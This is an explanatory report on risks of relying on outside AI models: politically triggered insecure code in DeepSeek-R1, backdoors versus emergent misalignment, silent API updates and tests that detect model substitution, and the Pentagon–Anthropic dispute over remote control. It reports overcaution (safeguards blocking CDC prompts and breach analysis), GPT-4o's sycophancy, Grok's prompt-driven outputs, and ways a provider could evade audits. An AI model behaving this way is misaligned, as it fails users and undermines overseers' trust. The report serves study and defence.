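The effect also passed into other models. DeepSeek made smaller versions of R1 by training existing models on R1's answers, including one based on Meta's Llama 70B. CrowdStrike found largely the same biases in that model, and they were often more extreme.

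An operator can avoid some of this without changing the weights, because the triggers were in the system prompt, which the operator writes. A software firm with a Tibetan customer could leave the customer's identity out of the prompt. But the firm would have to know about the problem first, and the customer's name might still reach the model through a file or a code comment.

### Slanted answers

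Since 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has measured how often Chinese models repeat the positions of the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). It compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones, and the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading CCP narratives (NIST, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, September 2025).

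CAISI later tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* reports a "CCP alignment score", the average percentage of CCP talking points that the model's answers agree with when it is asked about them. The score was about 26% in Chinese, about 7% in English, and minimal in Spanish and Arabic. CAISI had added questions since its DeepSeek evaluation, so the scores from the two evaluations can't be compared directly.

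Neither NIST summary states whether CAISI ran downloaded weights or used an API. This matters because a Chinese host may add its own censorship to whatever the model has learned. CrowdStrike's work with the raw weights shows that at least some political behaviour is in R1 itself, but it doesn't show how much of CAISI's fourfold difference would remain on the insurer's server.

The scores by language also show that the same model can be much more slanted in one deployment than in another. A European firm that uses Kimi K2 Thinking to answer letters in English would see much less of the slant than a newspaper that uses it to summarise Chinese sources. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* says CAISI has found that the alignment deepens with every new Chinese model, in English as well as Mandarin. Kimi K2 Thinking doesn't fit that description well, since it was no more censored in Chinese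 than DeepSeek's R1-0528 and less censored in English.

### Planted on purpose or picked up in training

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", so DeepSeek may have trained the model to follow the Communist Party's political line. That training may have taught the model to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with bad things in general, an association that then spread to code. Researchers have seen similar cases of what they call emergent misalignment, where training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly elsewhere. CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to confirm this possible explanation.

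An operator needs to know whether a harmful behavior is a planted backdoor or a side effect, because the two imply different threat models. A backdoor involves an attacker who knows the trigger and can choose when to use it. If the behavior is a side effect, there is no attacker, and the harm falls on whoever happens to mention the subject that triggers it.

| Evidence | Likely if somebody planted it | Likely if it is a side effect | DeepSeek-R1's code |
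|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | One exact phrase works and near misses fail | Many related subjects have some effect | Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong all have an effect |
| Strength | Works nearly every time | Shifts the average | From 19% to 27.2% in one case |
| Flaws | The same useful weakness each time | Assorted mistakes | Assorted, including code that was not valid PHP |
| Training data | Examples that pair the trigger with the flaw | Political examples with no flawed code | Not public |

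Most of this evidence suggests a side effect. An attacker who wanted access to Tibetan control systems would have little use for code that doesn't run. But a careful attacker could disguise a backdoor as an accident by making it weak and broad, so the outward behaviour can't show whether it was deliberate.

An investigator with DeepSeek's records could search the training data for examples that link politically sensitive subjects to flawed code, and could compare copies of the model saved before and after its political training. Outsiders could instead fine-tune a different model on pro-government political material that contains no code, then repeat CrowdStrike's prompts. If that model also began to write worse code for Uyghur customers, political training alone would be enough to explain why R1 does so.

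### The push to restrict models by origin

On 20 November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the CCP published a joint report on Chinese open-weight models in American business. The committees had gathered documents and briefings over seven months from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) summarises the report's 12 recommendations. The Republican chairmen want to bar models developed in China from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. They also want an "AI bill of materials" (a list of the models inside a product) and systematic testing of Chinese models.

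A ban of this kind applies to the weights wherever they run. A contractor that ran Qwen on its own disconnected server in Virginia would break the rule just as much as one that called Alibaba's API.

Some American rules already work this way, including the Department of Homeland Security's order on products built with DeepSeek. Bot Mutiny quotes the order as warning that the models themselves "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". Most of the other risks the order lists come from DeepSeek's servers and app, not from the weights. The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) notes that agencies can request an exception for a compelling reason and that the order does not ban private use. For the Pentagon and its contractors, the 2026 defence act bars AI from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, with waivers for research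 and testing, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*.

The US Energy Department's general AI policy, *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), contains no ban on downloaded weights, despite reports that the department restricts them. The policy, approved on 29 December 2025, doesn't single out any country. It requires a security official to approve a rigorous assessment of any open-source model that falls outside the government's usual approval scheme for cloud services. An official at one of the department's laboratories could presumably reject a Chinese model under this policy, but would do so after an assessment. DeepSeek is a separate case because the Homeland Security order applies to all civilian agencies, including the Energy Department.

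### The case for restricting by origin

The chairmen's argument is strongest on backdoors, because nobody can yet show that a large model has none. Anyone who uses such a model therefore relies to some extent on the people who trained it. If a government can compel those people to cooperate, a good test result doesn't remove the doubt. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* cites as a precedent the US Commerce Department's June 2024 ban on Kaspersky's antivirus software. The department banned it, regardless of how well it performed, because Russian law could force the company to help the intelligence services.

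The comparison with Kaspersky is imperfect because antivirus software has deep access to a computer and receives constant updates from its maker, so the maker can turn it against a customer at any time. The developer of a downloaded model has no such channel, so it would have to plant a backdoor before release, in a file that researchers worldwide can examine. That makes an attack harder, though the research on detection shows that they might not find the backdoor.

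Poisoned web pages are a problem for developers in every country. An American company that trains on the public web may also have collected 250 documents that someone planted, and a rule based on country of origin would still allow its model. Origin is some evidence of what a developer might do deliberately, but very little evidence of what outsiders have done to the data.

The chairmen also cite Huawei as a precedent. American phone companies kept buying its equipment after a congressional warning in 2012 because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to remove it. The House Homeland Security Committee expects models to be harder to remove, since a company can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products. CrowdStrike's result supports part of this, because the bias survived in the Llama model trained on R1's answers, which started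 from different weights and has a partly different name.

The same example shows why the rule would be hard to apply. Meta trained the original Llama in the United States, and DeepSeek then trained it further on text from a Chinese model. Fedasiuk warns that a broad ban would cover thousands of models adapted by people with no connection to China's security services. He also considers such a ban unenforceable, because dozens of sites offer copies. A government also cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

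### The case for testing every model

Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes that the United States test all sufficiently capable models, wherever they come from, and admit those that pass. Its author sees the argument that only Chinese open models are too risky as a cover for protectionism. Bans also have a security drawback. After a break-in at Hugging Face, an American model's safeguards blocked requests for help analysing the attack, so the company's staff ran GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on their own machines.

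The proposed tests cover cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control. A model could pass all three and still write worse code for Tibetan customers or contain a backdoor. The tests would also need to cover triggered behaviour and political slant to address the concerns of a ban's supporters, and there is no reliable test for backdoors.

*Test, Standardize, Restrict* combines the two approaches. It proposes testing Chinese models and publishing the results, writing standards that apply to every model, and then using the findings to restrict particular developers, models or uses. It lists backdoors among the things that standards could measure, which is optimistic given how easily an attacker can defeat the 2026 detectors. Its claim that little testing happens now is better supported. Microsoft states in its documentation that models it hosts but doesn't sell directly "have not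 been evaluated by Microsoft", and it leaves the customer to assess their risks.

Any American restriction on the weights themselves may also be challenged in court. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, finds it unclear whether weights count as speech and argues that any licensing scheme should include free-speech protections in case they do. A rule about what federal agencies and contractors may use is probably easier to defend than one about what anyone may publish or download.

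The chairmen and their critics are closer on policy than they sound. The House recommendations include systematic testing, and their proposed ban targets federal work and critical infrastructure, so it depends partly on how a model is used. The remaining disagreement is over whether a Chinese model that passed every available test should be allowed to run part of a power grid. The case for considering origin is good there, because no test can rule out a trigger, and a single triggered failure could do great damage before anyone intervened. The case is much weaker for the insurer's drafting assistant, because a clerk reads every letter before it goes out.

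## Unannounced changes behind an API

Testing a model for hidden triggers or slanted answers helps only if the same model stays in use afterwards. An insurer that runs the weights itself can keep the file unchanged. If it calls an API, it depends on an endpoint, which is a web address and a model name. A silent update is an unannounced change to what an endpoint serves.

### What can change behind one name

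The word "update" suggests a new model, but some silent updates leave every number in the weights exactly as it was.

| Change | Weights after the change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| New weights under an old name | Different | GPT-4o in ChatGPT, April 2025 |
| Quantization | Same checkpoint, rounded numbers | A host converts a release to eight bits to save memory |
| New serving software, hardware or settings | Identical | A compiler bug in Claude's servers, August 2025 |
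| Routing some requests to another model | Different for those requests | A reseller answers with a cheaper model |
| Redirect from a retired name | Different | Grok 4's dated name, May 2026 |
| Edit to the system prompt or product settings | Identical | Claude Code, April 2026 |

These changes can look alike from outside. If the insurer's drafts suddenly get worse, the cause might be new weights or one extra sentence in a system prompt.

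Some changes are announced to only some of the people they affect. If the insurer bought its drafting software from a startup, the API vendor would notify the startup, which might not tell the insurer.

### Three bugs in Claude's servers

In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began to complain of worse answers. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traces the complaints to three overlapping bugs in how the company served the models.

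From 5 August, one bug in Anthropic's systems sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs than usual. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August made this far more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025).

This bug affected the same model much less at some hosts than at others. The share of Sonnet 4 requests sent to the wrong kind of server peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. But about 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message misrouted, and their follow-up messages tended to go to the wrong kind of server too.

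Another bug came from a wrong setting on some of the servers that use Google's TPU chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens (word fragments) that should almost never appear, so Thai or Chinese characters turned up in English answers.

The hardest bug to find was in a compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for a chip. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the serving software picks from the most likely ones. To save time, Anthropic found these tokens with an approximate method, and the compiler bug sometimes made this method miss the most likely token. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the bug until late August, when engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the cause. After that, the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

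The compiler bug and the wrong setting degraded the output after the model had calculated its probabilities, and left the weights unchanged. When requests were misrouted, customers could not tell whether the other servers held identical weights.

On 9 September, five weeks after the misrouting began, Anthropic published an incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), describing the first two problems it had identified. Its benchmarks and safety evaluations had missed the decline in quality. Its privacy controls slowed the investigation by limiting engineers' access to the affected conversations. Anthropic says it never lowers quality to cope with demand, but outsiders have to take this on trust.

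### An extra line in a prompt

The next round of complaints concerned changes to Claude Code itself. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three, all made in March and April 2026:

- On 4 March the company lowered the default "reasoning effort", which controls how long the model thinks before it answers, from high to medium.
- On 26 March it tried to save time by clearing old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour. A bug cleared it again on every later turn, so Claude kept losing track of why it had made its earlier choices.
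- On 16 April it added a line to the system prompt that limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100.

Anthropic had tested the new prompt line for several weeks and seen no loss of quality. When it later ran a broader set of tests with and without individual lines of the prompt, one evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the line on 20 April, after it had already reversed the lower effort setting and fixed the bug.

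InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that none of these changes affected the weights or the API. A firm that called the same models from its own harness would have noticed nothing, while a firm that used Claude Code got a more forgetful agent. A message inside the product did explain the lower effort setting, but most users kept the new default.

People with access to a system prompt can also edit it to steer users. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) count three incidents in 2025 in which xAI's Grok ran on the social network X with a modified prompt. xAI blamed rogue employees for two of them and a bad update for the third.

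### New weights under an old name

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o in April 2025 changed the weights. The company had kept training the model and releasing the results in ChatGPT under the same name, with five major updates in about a year. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI suspects that several changes combined to cause this, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

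OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. On Sunday night it edited the system prompt to limit the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day. In less than a week, the name GPT-4o had referred to the old weights, the new weights, the new weights with a different prompt, and the old weights again.

OpenAI hadn't announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. Its automated tests looked good and the users in a small trial liked the new version, though some expert testers thought it felt slightly off. None of the launch checks tested for sycophancy. Simon Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust the test and trial results over the expert testers' judgment.

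### Old names that lead to new models

A vendor can also retire a model and keep its name working. On 15 May 2026 xAI retired eight models from its API. Its first notice, which Willison quotes, gave customers about two weeks and warned that requests to the old names would "no longer work". According to its later guide, *Grok Model Retirement on May 15, 2026*, xAI instead redirects those requests. Six of the eight names now lead to Grok 4.3, with reasoning effort set to low or none, and customers pay Grok 4.3's prices.

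The redirect spares customers a sudden breakdown, but it also removes the error message that would have alerted them to the change. If the insurer had missed the notice, a shutdown would have stopped its drafting system that afternoon, and somebody would have investigated. With the redirect, a different model would start writing to claimants, and the insurer might not notice until it received the bill.

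The same retirement differed on other platforms. GitHub's *Upcoming deprecation of Grok Code Fast 1* (2026) told users of its coding assistant to switch models by 15 May. According to *xAI Grok 4 Fast (Deprecated)*, Oracle's cloud service kept Grok 4 Fast until 15 August, three months after xAI's own API stopped serving it.

Resellers give customers even less information about which model is answering. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", which sell access to well-known models, often in countries the developers don't serve, without documenting where requests go. They found 17 of these services in the code behind 187 academic papers and tested 24 endpoints at three of them. Eleven failed a fingerprint check, which compares an endpoint's answers with those of known models. On a set of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through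 Google's own API but only about 37% through the resellers.

A failed fingerprint check is evidence that a model was swapped, but not proof. The three services are also a poor guide to large cloud providers, which document their supply and sign contracts. Still, the problem is serious for the researchers and their papers' readers, because some published results may describe a model the researchers never used.

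### Stating the question as a hypothesis

The obvious ways to check which model an endpoint is running don't work well. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested several in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* When asked about their own size or precision, models answered reliably less than 5% of the time, and a line in the system prompt could make one model claim to be another. Comparing answers word for word also failed, even with the software set to always pick the most likely token. Across 100 prompts, no answer from a commercial API exactly matched the one from the team's own copy of the same model.

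Benchmarks can fail to detect a quantized copy of a model. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, and an eight-bit copy scored 77.8%. Repeating benchmarks is also expensive. One volunteer project that tested five models four times a day cost $5 a day and stopped after 40 days. An influential 2023 study of how ChatGPT's behaviour changed also relied on benchmarks, but Chauvin and colleagues point out that it compared versions publicly known to be different.

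Researchers now treat the problem as a statistical one. A model usually picks each token partly at random, so it gives different answers to the same prompt. The tester therefore compares two collections of answers, one from a trusted reference and one from the endpoint. The null hypothesis is that both come from the same distribution:

H₀: P(y | x) = Q(y | x) for every prompt x in the test.

Here P(y | x) is the probability that the reference gives answer y to prompt x, and Q(y | x) is the same probability for the endpoint. The tester rejects H₀ if the two collections differ by more than chance would plausibly produce. The significance level, usually 5%, is how often the tester will tolerate a false alarm when nothing has changed. The power of a test is how often it detects a real change.

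H₀ is about the model's answers, so rejecting it does not show that the weights differ. A compiler bug can make identical weights fail the test, and a lightly quantized copy can pass even though its weights have changed.

### Comparing the text of the answers

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares an endpoint with a reference using only the text of their answers. The reference can be a downloaded copy of the weights or the same endpoint at an earlier date. The tester typically sends 25 prompts, ten times each, to both the reference and the endpoint.

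The method then lines up pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions at which they have the same token. From the average counts it calculates a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD = (agreement within the reference answers) + (agreement within the endpoint's answers) − 2 × (agreement between the two sets).

Suppose two reference answers agree at 12 positions on average, as do two endpoint answers. If a reference answer and an endpoint answer also agree at 12 on average, the distance is 12 + 12 − 24 = 0. If they agree at only 9, it is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. To check whether a distance of 6 could be due to chance, the tester shuffles all the answers into two random groups, recalculates the distance and repeats this many times. If the random groups almost never produce a distance of 6 or more, the tester rejects H₀.

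The test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized models and models with a hidden watermark. It was much weaker at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. It detected fine-tuning on a single pass through 1,000 examples more than half the time.

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints at nine companies that served Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, at a cost of less than $1 per audit. Eleven endpoints gave answers that differed from those of Meta's released weights, even though the researchers accepted either full or 16-bit precision. Perplexity's copy of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Only two of the nine companies disclosed that they used techniques that could alter the answers. (Liang is a co-founder of one of those two, Together AI, whose endpoints all passed, as the paper discloses.)

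The audit couldn't establish why the eleven endpoints differed, and such differences can have trivial causes. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025), the same test flagged Hugging Face's copy of a Mistral model every time. Hugging Face's software was dropping the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every later character by one position. After the researchers restored the space, the test flagged the model about 21% of the time.

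A dishonest provider could also learn to recognise the test, because the same 25 unusual prompts sent ten times each don't look like ordinary customer traffic. It could then route those prompts to the genuine model and everyone else's to the cheaper one.

### Ranking each answer against a reference

Zhu and colleagues designed their own test to be harder to spot. The tester sends each of 100 prompts from real conversations to the endpoint only once, and a trusted local copy of the model answers every prompt 100 times. Producing these 10,000 local answers requires a graphics card. It also requires the model's weights, so only the developer can use the test on a closed model.

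The test scores how surprising each answer is. For each token in the answer, the reference model ranks all possible tokens from most to least likely, and the software records the actual token's rank. The score is the average logarithm of these ranks. The tester then finds where the endpoint's score falls among the scores of the 100 local answers to the same prompt.

If the endpoint serves the same model, its answer is equally likely to fall anywhere in that ranking. Over 100 prompts, about ten answers should fall in each tenth of the range. If a quantized copy tends to choose less likely words, too many of its answers will fall at the surprising end. The Cramér–von Mises test checks whether the spread is too uneven to be chance.

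Zhu and colleagues simulated providers that substituted anywhere from none to all of their answers, and averaged their test's power, or chance of detecting the substitution, over that range. For four-bit copies of three models, the averages ranged from 0.39 to 0.64, compared with 0.21 to 0.63 for the test by Gao and colleagues. For eight-bit copies of Gemma and Mistral, the average was about 0.05, no better than the test's false-alarm rate. The test was much better at detecting a hidden instruction to ignore safety rules, with averages from 0.86 to 0.90.

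So with 100 queries the insurer would probably notice a tampered prompt but might well miss eight-bit rounding. That weakness is tolerable if rounding does little harm, as with Llama 3 70B, but Cai and colleagues saw the smaller Llama 3 8B's score on a set of mathematics problems fall from about 20% to 15%.

Nobody has yet tried the ranking test against a provider that knows how the test works. Such a provider might predict which prompts would give unusual scores and send only those to the genuine model.

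### Tracking log-probabilities

Some APIs return the log-probabilities of the model's most likely next tokens as well as text. These contain far more information than the chosen token alone. Chauvin and colleagues compare an endpoint's current log-probabilities with earlier ones to detect changes. Their method doesn't require a copy of the weights, so it also works on closed models.

The tester sends the single letter "x", asks for one token in reply, and repeats this over time. The numbers wobble even when nothing has changed, because the servers process different batches of requests together and use different machines. The method therefore averages each token's log-probability over, say, ten requests before and ten after a given date. The test statistic is the average gap between the two sets of averages:

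S = (1/n) × Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|,

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the earlier and later averages for token i, and n is the number of tokens. Shuffling the requests between the two periods shows how large S would be by chance.

This method could detect a single step of fine-tuning or the removal of about one weight in a thousand. The text test by Gao and colleagues was reliable only after about half the weights had been removed. Hourly sampling for a year would cost about $0.14 at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 for the text test.

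Chauvin and colleagues tracked 189 endpoints at ten providers every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them affecting open-weight models. Hosts of open-weight models ran most of the endpoints, but they also had a higher rate of suspected changes. They averaged about one per endpoint each year, compared with about one every four years for OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure. OpenAI's 19 endpoints showed none.

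These changes are only suspected, because no provider confirmed one. The researchers asked four providers. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. An operator who chose an open-weight model for its transparency could easily have missed a change of this kind.

A provider can defeat the method by withholding log-probabilities. Only 23% of the endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many hosts, returned them. A provider can also refuse requests for very short answers, as OpenAI began to do in September 2025 for GPT-4.1 requests sent through OpenRouter, or recognise the letter "x" and return stored log-probabilities. The method would also have missed the changes to Claude Code, because they never reached the API.

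### A provider that substitutes only sometimes

Suppose a provider sends 10% of requests, chosen at random, to a cheaper model, and a tester makes 20 queries. Each query has a 0.9 chance of reaching the genuine model, so all 20 do with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. The chance that the tester sees at least one substituted response is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88.

In the other 12% of cases the tester has 20 genuine answers, and no analysis of them can reveal the substitution. That limits the power of any test on those queries to about 88%. (False alarms could add a little: with a 5% significance level, about half a percentage point.)

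Sending more queries raises the chance of seeing at least one substituted response, to 99% with 44 queries. Catching rarer problems takes many more. When Anthropic was misrouting 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, 20 independent queries would have had only a 15% chance of including a misrouted one, and a tester would have needed about 370 to reach 95%.

Receiving a substituted response is also much easier than detecting the substitution. Cai and colleagues mixed answers from an eight-bit copy of a Llama model with answers from the original. When the copy supplied 20% of the answers, the text test rejected the null hypothesis of no substitution about 5% of the time, no more often than if the provider had been honest. The sample almost certainly contained substituted answers, but the genuine ones diluted the difference too much for the test to detect it.

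The calculation also assumes that the provider treats each request independently. With sticky routing like Anthropic's, 20 questions in one conversation might all go to the same server, and the tester would learn little more than from one question. The insurer should therefore spread its test questions over separate sessions and mix them with its real letters. Even then, a provider could give different customers different models, and a test of one account would not show which models the others receive.

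### What a pinned version promises

Many vendors offer version pinning through dated model names, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, which let customers stay on one release while the general name moves to newer ones. A dated name implies that the vendor won't put a later release under it while the vendor still supports that version. Chauvin and colleagues saw no change in the gpt-4o-2024-08-06 endpoint between June and December 2025, which is some evidence that vendors do keep a dated name on one release.

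A pinned model name would protect the insurer from an update like OpenAI's in April 2025, but not from a fault in how the servers run the weights, such as Anthropic's compiler bug. It also doesn't prevent changes to the system prompt or default settings of a product built on the model, like the changes that caused problems for Claude Code users.

The promise lasts only as long as the vendor supports the version. One of the names that xAI redirected was grok-4-0709, which looks like it refers to one specific version. Since May 2026, programs that request it have received answers from Grok 4.3. The insurer should check the retirement date when it chooses a pinned version, and check whether the API reports which model answered.

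Special hardware could let customers verify a pinned name. Recent Nvidia processors can run a model in a sealed area of the chip that provides signed evidence of the code and weights inside. Cai and colleagues found that this reduced a busy server's token output by less than 3%, but by about 15% when the server handled only one request at a time. Customers would still have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and the provider would have to agree to offer the service.

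### What a file hash fixes

A self-hosting insurer can pin the model version itself by recording the hash of its weights file on the day it runs its tests and checking the hash again later.

A matching hash doesn't rule out changes in the rest of the serving stack. Cai and colleagues ran identical weights and found that the log-probabilities differed slightly between two common serving programs and between two types of Nvidia processor. Such differences are usually small. When Zhu and colleagues moved three models from one Nvidia card to another, their test found no significant change.

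Mistakes in local software can be larger. Zhu and colleagues cite a bug report about LM Studio, a program for running models on a personal computer. When only one model was loaded, the program's server ignored the model name in the request and answered with the loaded model. An insurer's engineer could check the hash of the right file while the server ran a different one. The insurer therefore needs to record the software version, settings and prompt template alongside the hash, and confirm which file the server has loaded.

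Self-hosted models also don't receive fixes automatically. Operators who didn't install Ollama's February 2026 release kept the memory leak it fixed. The same applies to faults in the weights. OpenAI took about a day to remove the sycophantic GPT-4o from ChatGPT for all users. If OpenAI had published those weights for download, each copy would have kept flattering users until its operator heard about the problem and replaced the file.

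## What a vendor can change or withdraw on purpose

OpenAI could remove the flattering version of GPT-4o within a day because every copy in ChatGPT ran on servers it controlled. A vendor with the same control could also make a model worse on purpose, or withdraw it. Remote behaviour change means that whoever runs a model deliberately alters how it responds to people elsewhere, or stops it from responding at all.

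A remote behaviour change that the vendor doesn't disclose is also a silent update. Many silent updates are accidents or attempts to save money, and they affect whoever is using the endpoint, but someone who changes a model's behaviour on purpose can choose whom to affect.

### How a host can single out a customer

Every request to a commercial API carries a key that identifies the account to bill. The host can also use this key to treat requests from different accounts differently.

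| What the host changes | What it could do to the insurer alone | What the insurer would see |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Add a hidden instruction to requests that carry the insurer's key | Drafts that lean one way, for example towards rejecting claims |
| Routing | Send the insurer's letters to a weaker or specially trained model | Worse or subtly different drafts |
| Filters | Block or rewrite some answers after the model has produced them | Refusals or missing passages |
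| Regional rules | Refuse requests from the insurer's country | An error message, which its competitors at home also get |
| Access | Cancel the key | An error message on every request |

The insurer would notice a cancelled key within minutes but might never notice a hidden instruction. It could find out whether the vendor treats its account differently by opening a second account under another name, sending both accounts the same letters and comparing the drafts. This test would miss a rule that applied only to letters mentioning a particular claimant, unless the test letters included that name.

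Vendors do cut off particular customers for commercial reasons. In June 2025 Anthropic withdrew most of the capacity it sold directly to Windsurf, a coding tool that Anthropic's rival OpenAI was reportedly about to buy. Windsurf said it had less than five days' notice.

### Grok's instructions on X

Three changes to Grok's prompt in 2025 altered the model's answers without new weights. In February, users found an instruction in its system prompt to ignore sources accusing Elon Musk, who owns xAI, or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder said an employee had added the instruction without asking anyone.

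On 14 May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on X. xAI said somebody had edited the bot's prompt without authorisation to make it give a particular answer on a political topic. In July, the bot praised Hitler. xAI blamed an update that had restored old instructions for 16 hours, including one to match the tone of the post the bot was answering. The company said the fault was in code upstream of the bot and was unrelated to the underlying language model.

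The February and May edits were deliberate, at least for the employees who made them. xAI said the July update was a mistake, although somebody had earlier written those instructions on purpose. None of the three changes targeted individual users.

People who questioned the bot on X received answers shaped by xAI's prompt. A developer who called the same model through xAI's API would have written their own system prompt, so the request would not have included the lines that caused the trouble. The developer still would not have had complete control, because xAI could also add text to API requests on its own servers.

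After the May incident, xAI began publishing Grok's prompts. Outsiders can now read and complain about them, but they still have to trust that the servers use the published text.

### The Pentagon's claim about Claude

The most important dispute over remote control is between Anthropic, an American company, and the US government. US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users, since March 2025. The terms prohibited using the models for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

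In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. *Anthropic's Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* explains that the company kept them because it considers today's models too unreliable for such weapons and such surveillance a violation of fundamental rights. On 3 March 2026 Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk.

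The Pentagon told a court that Anthropic might try to switch Claude off or "preemptively alter the behavior of its model" before or during a military operation if it believed the military was crossing the company's red lines (quoted in Engadget's *Defense Department says Anthropic poses 'unacceptable risk' to national security*). Part of the evidence was that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection to that use.

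Anthropic said it can't manipulate Claude once the model is running in classified military networks, Newsday reported in April 2026. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of how that deployment works. Anthropic supplies a model to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors. Cloud providers and the Pentagon test it, and the Pentagon approves it before anyone uses it in operations. From then on, Anthropic cannot see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. A monitoring tool gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the tool cannot block anything.

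This description comes from Anthropic's head of public sector, who has an obvious interest in it. But the government offered no evidence against it, and its lawyers relied on his account of the testing. The government also changed its argument. On 17 March Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the Pentagon's risk memo, declared it reasonably likely that Anthropic would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. His next declaration, a week later, discussed only the risk from new versions. Government lawyers eventually wrote that real-time access "is not DoW's true concern".

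Each of the claims in the case depends on a different fact about the deployment:

| Claim | What would have to be true | What the court record shows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic could switch Claude off during an operation | Requests go to Anthropic's servers, or Anthropic has a connection to the running model | Anthropic has no access after deployment |
| Anthropic could alter Claude during an operation | The same, or new versions install themselves | A new model replaces the old one only after testing and approval |
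| Anthropic could veto a use of Claude | The contract requires its permission, or it can block the use | The contract prohibits two uses, but Anthropic cannot see or block a breach |
| Anthropic could hide something in the next version | The Pentagon installs new versions, and its tests can miss hidden behaviour | The Pentagon tests each version, but did not explain why testing would be insufficient |

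The claim about a veto is better supported than the claims about switching Claude off. According to Michael, Anthropic said in a meeting on 4 December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its red lines. If the Pentagon had agreed and kept to the contract, an urgent operation might have had to wait for a phone call, which would have given Anthropic influence over the operation even though it had no technical control of the model.

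Anthropic has more control over the commercial version of Claude, which has safeguards that can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene in real time. In 2025 the commercial model refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to resolve the problem. Officials therefore need to know which version of Claude an agency uses to tell whether Anthropic can interfere.

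### Two rulings and a pending petition

Two federal courts have ruled on the designation, under different laws. On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California set aside the version based on a procurement law that covers sabotage by an "adversary". She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. On the danger of a poisoned update, she observed that many defence technology suppliers could try to slip unwanted functions into their products, and that Anthropic differed from them because it had asked questions and argued in public about its contract.

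On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the other version by two votes to one under a 2018 law on supply chain security. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article by a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in the case, explains that the majority read two of the law's words broadly. To "manipulate" a product could mean to control it skilfully, and to "deny" a function could mean to decline to allow it, so Anthropic's motives didn't matter. Judge Henderson, dissenting, thought the law was about deliberate subversion by deceptive means.

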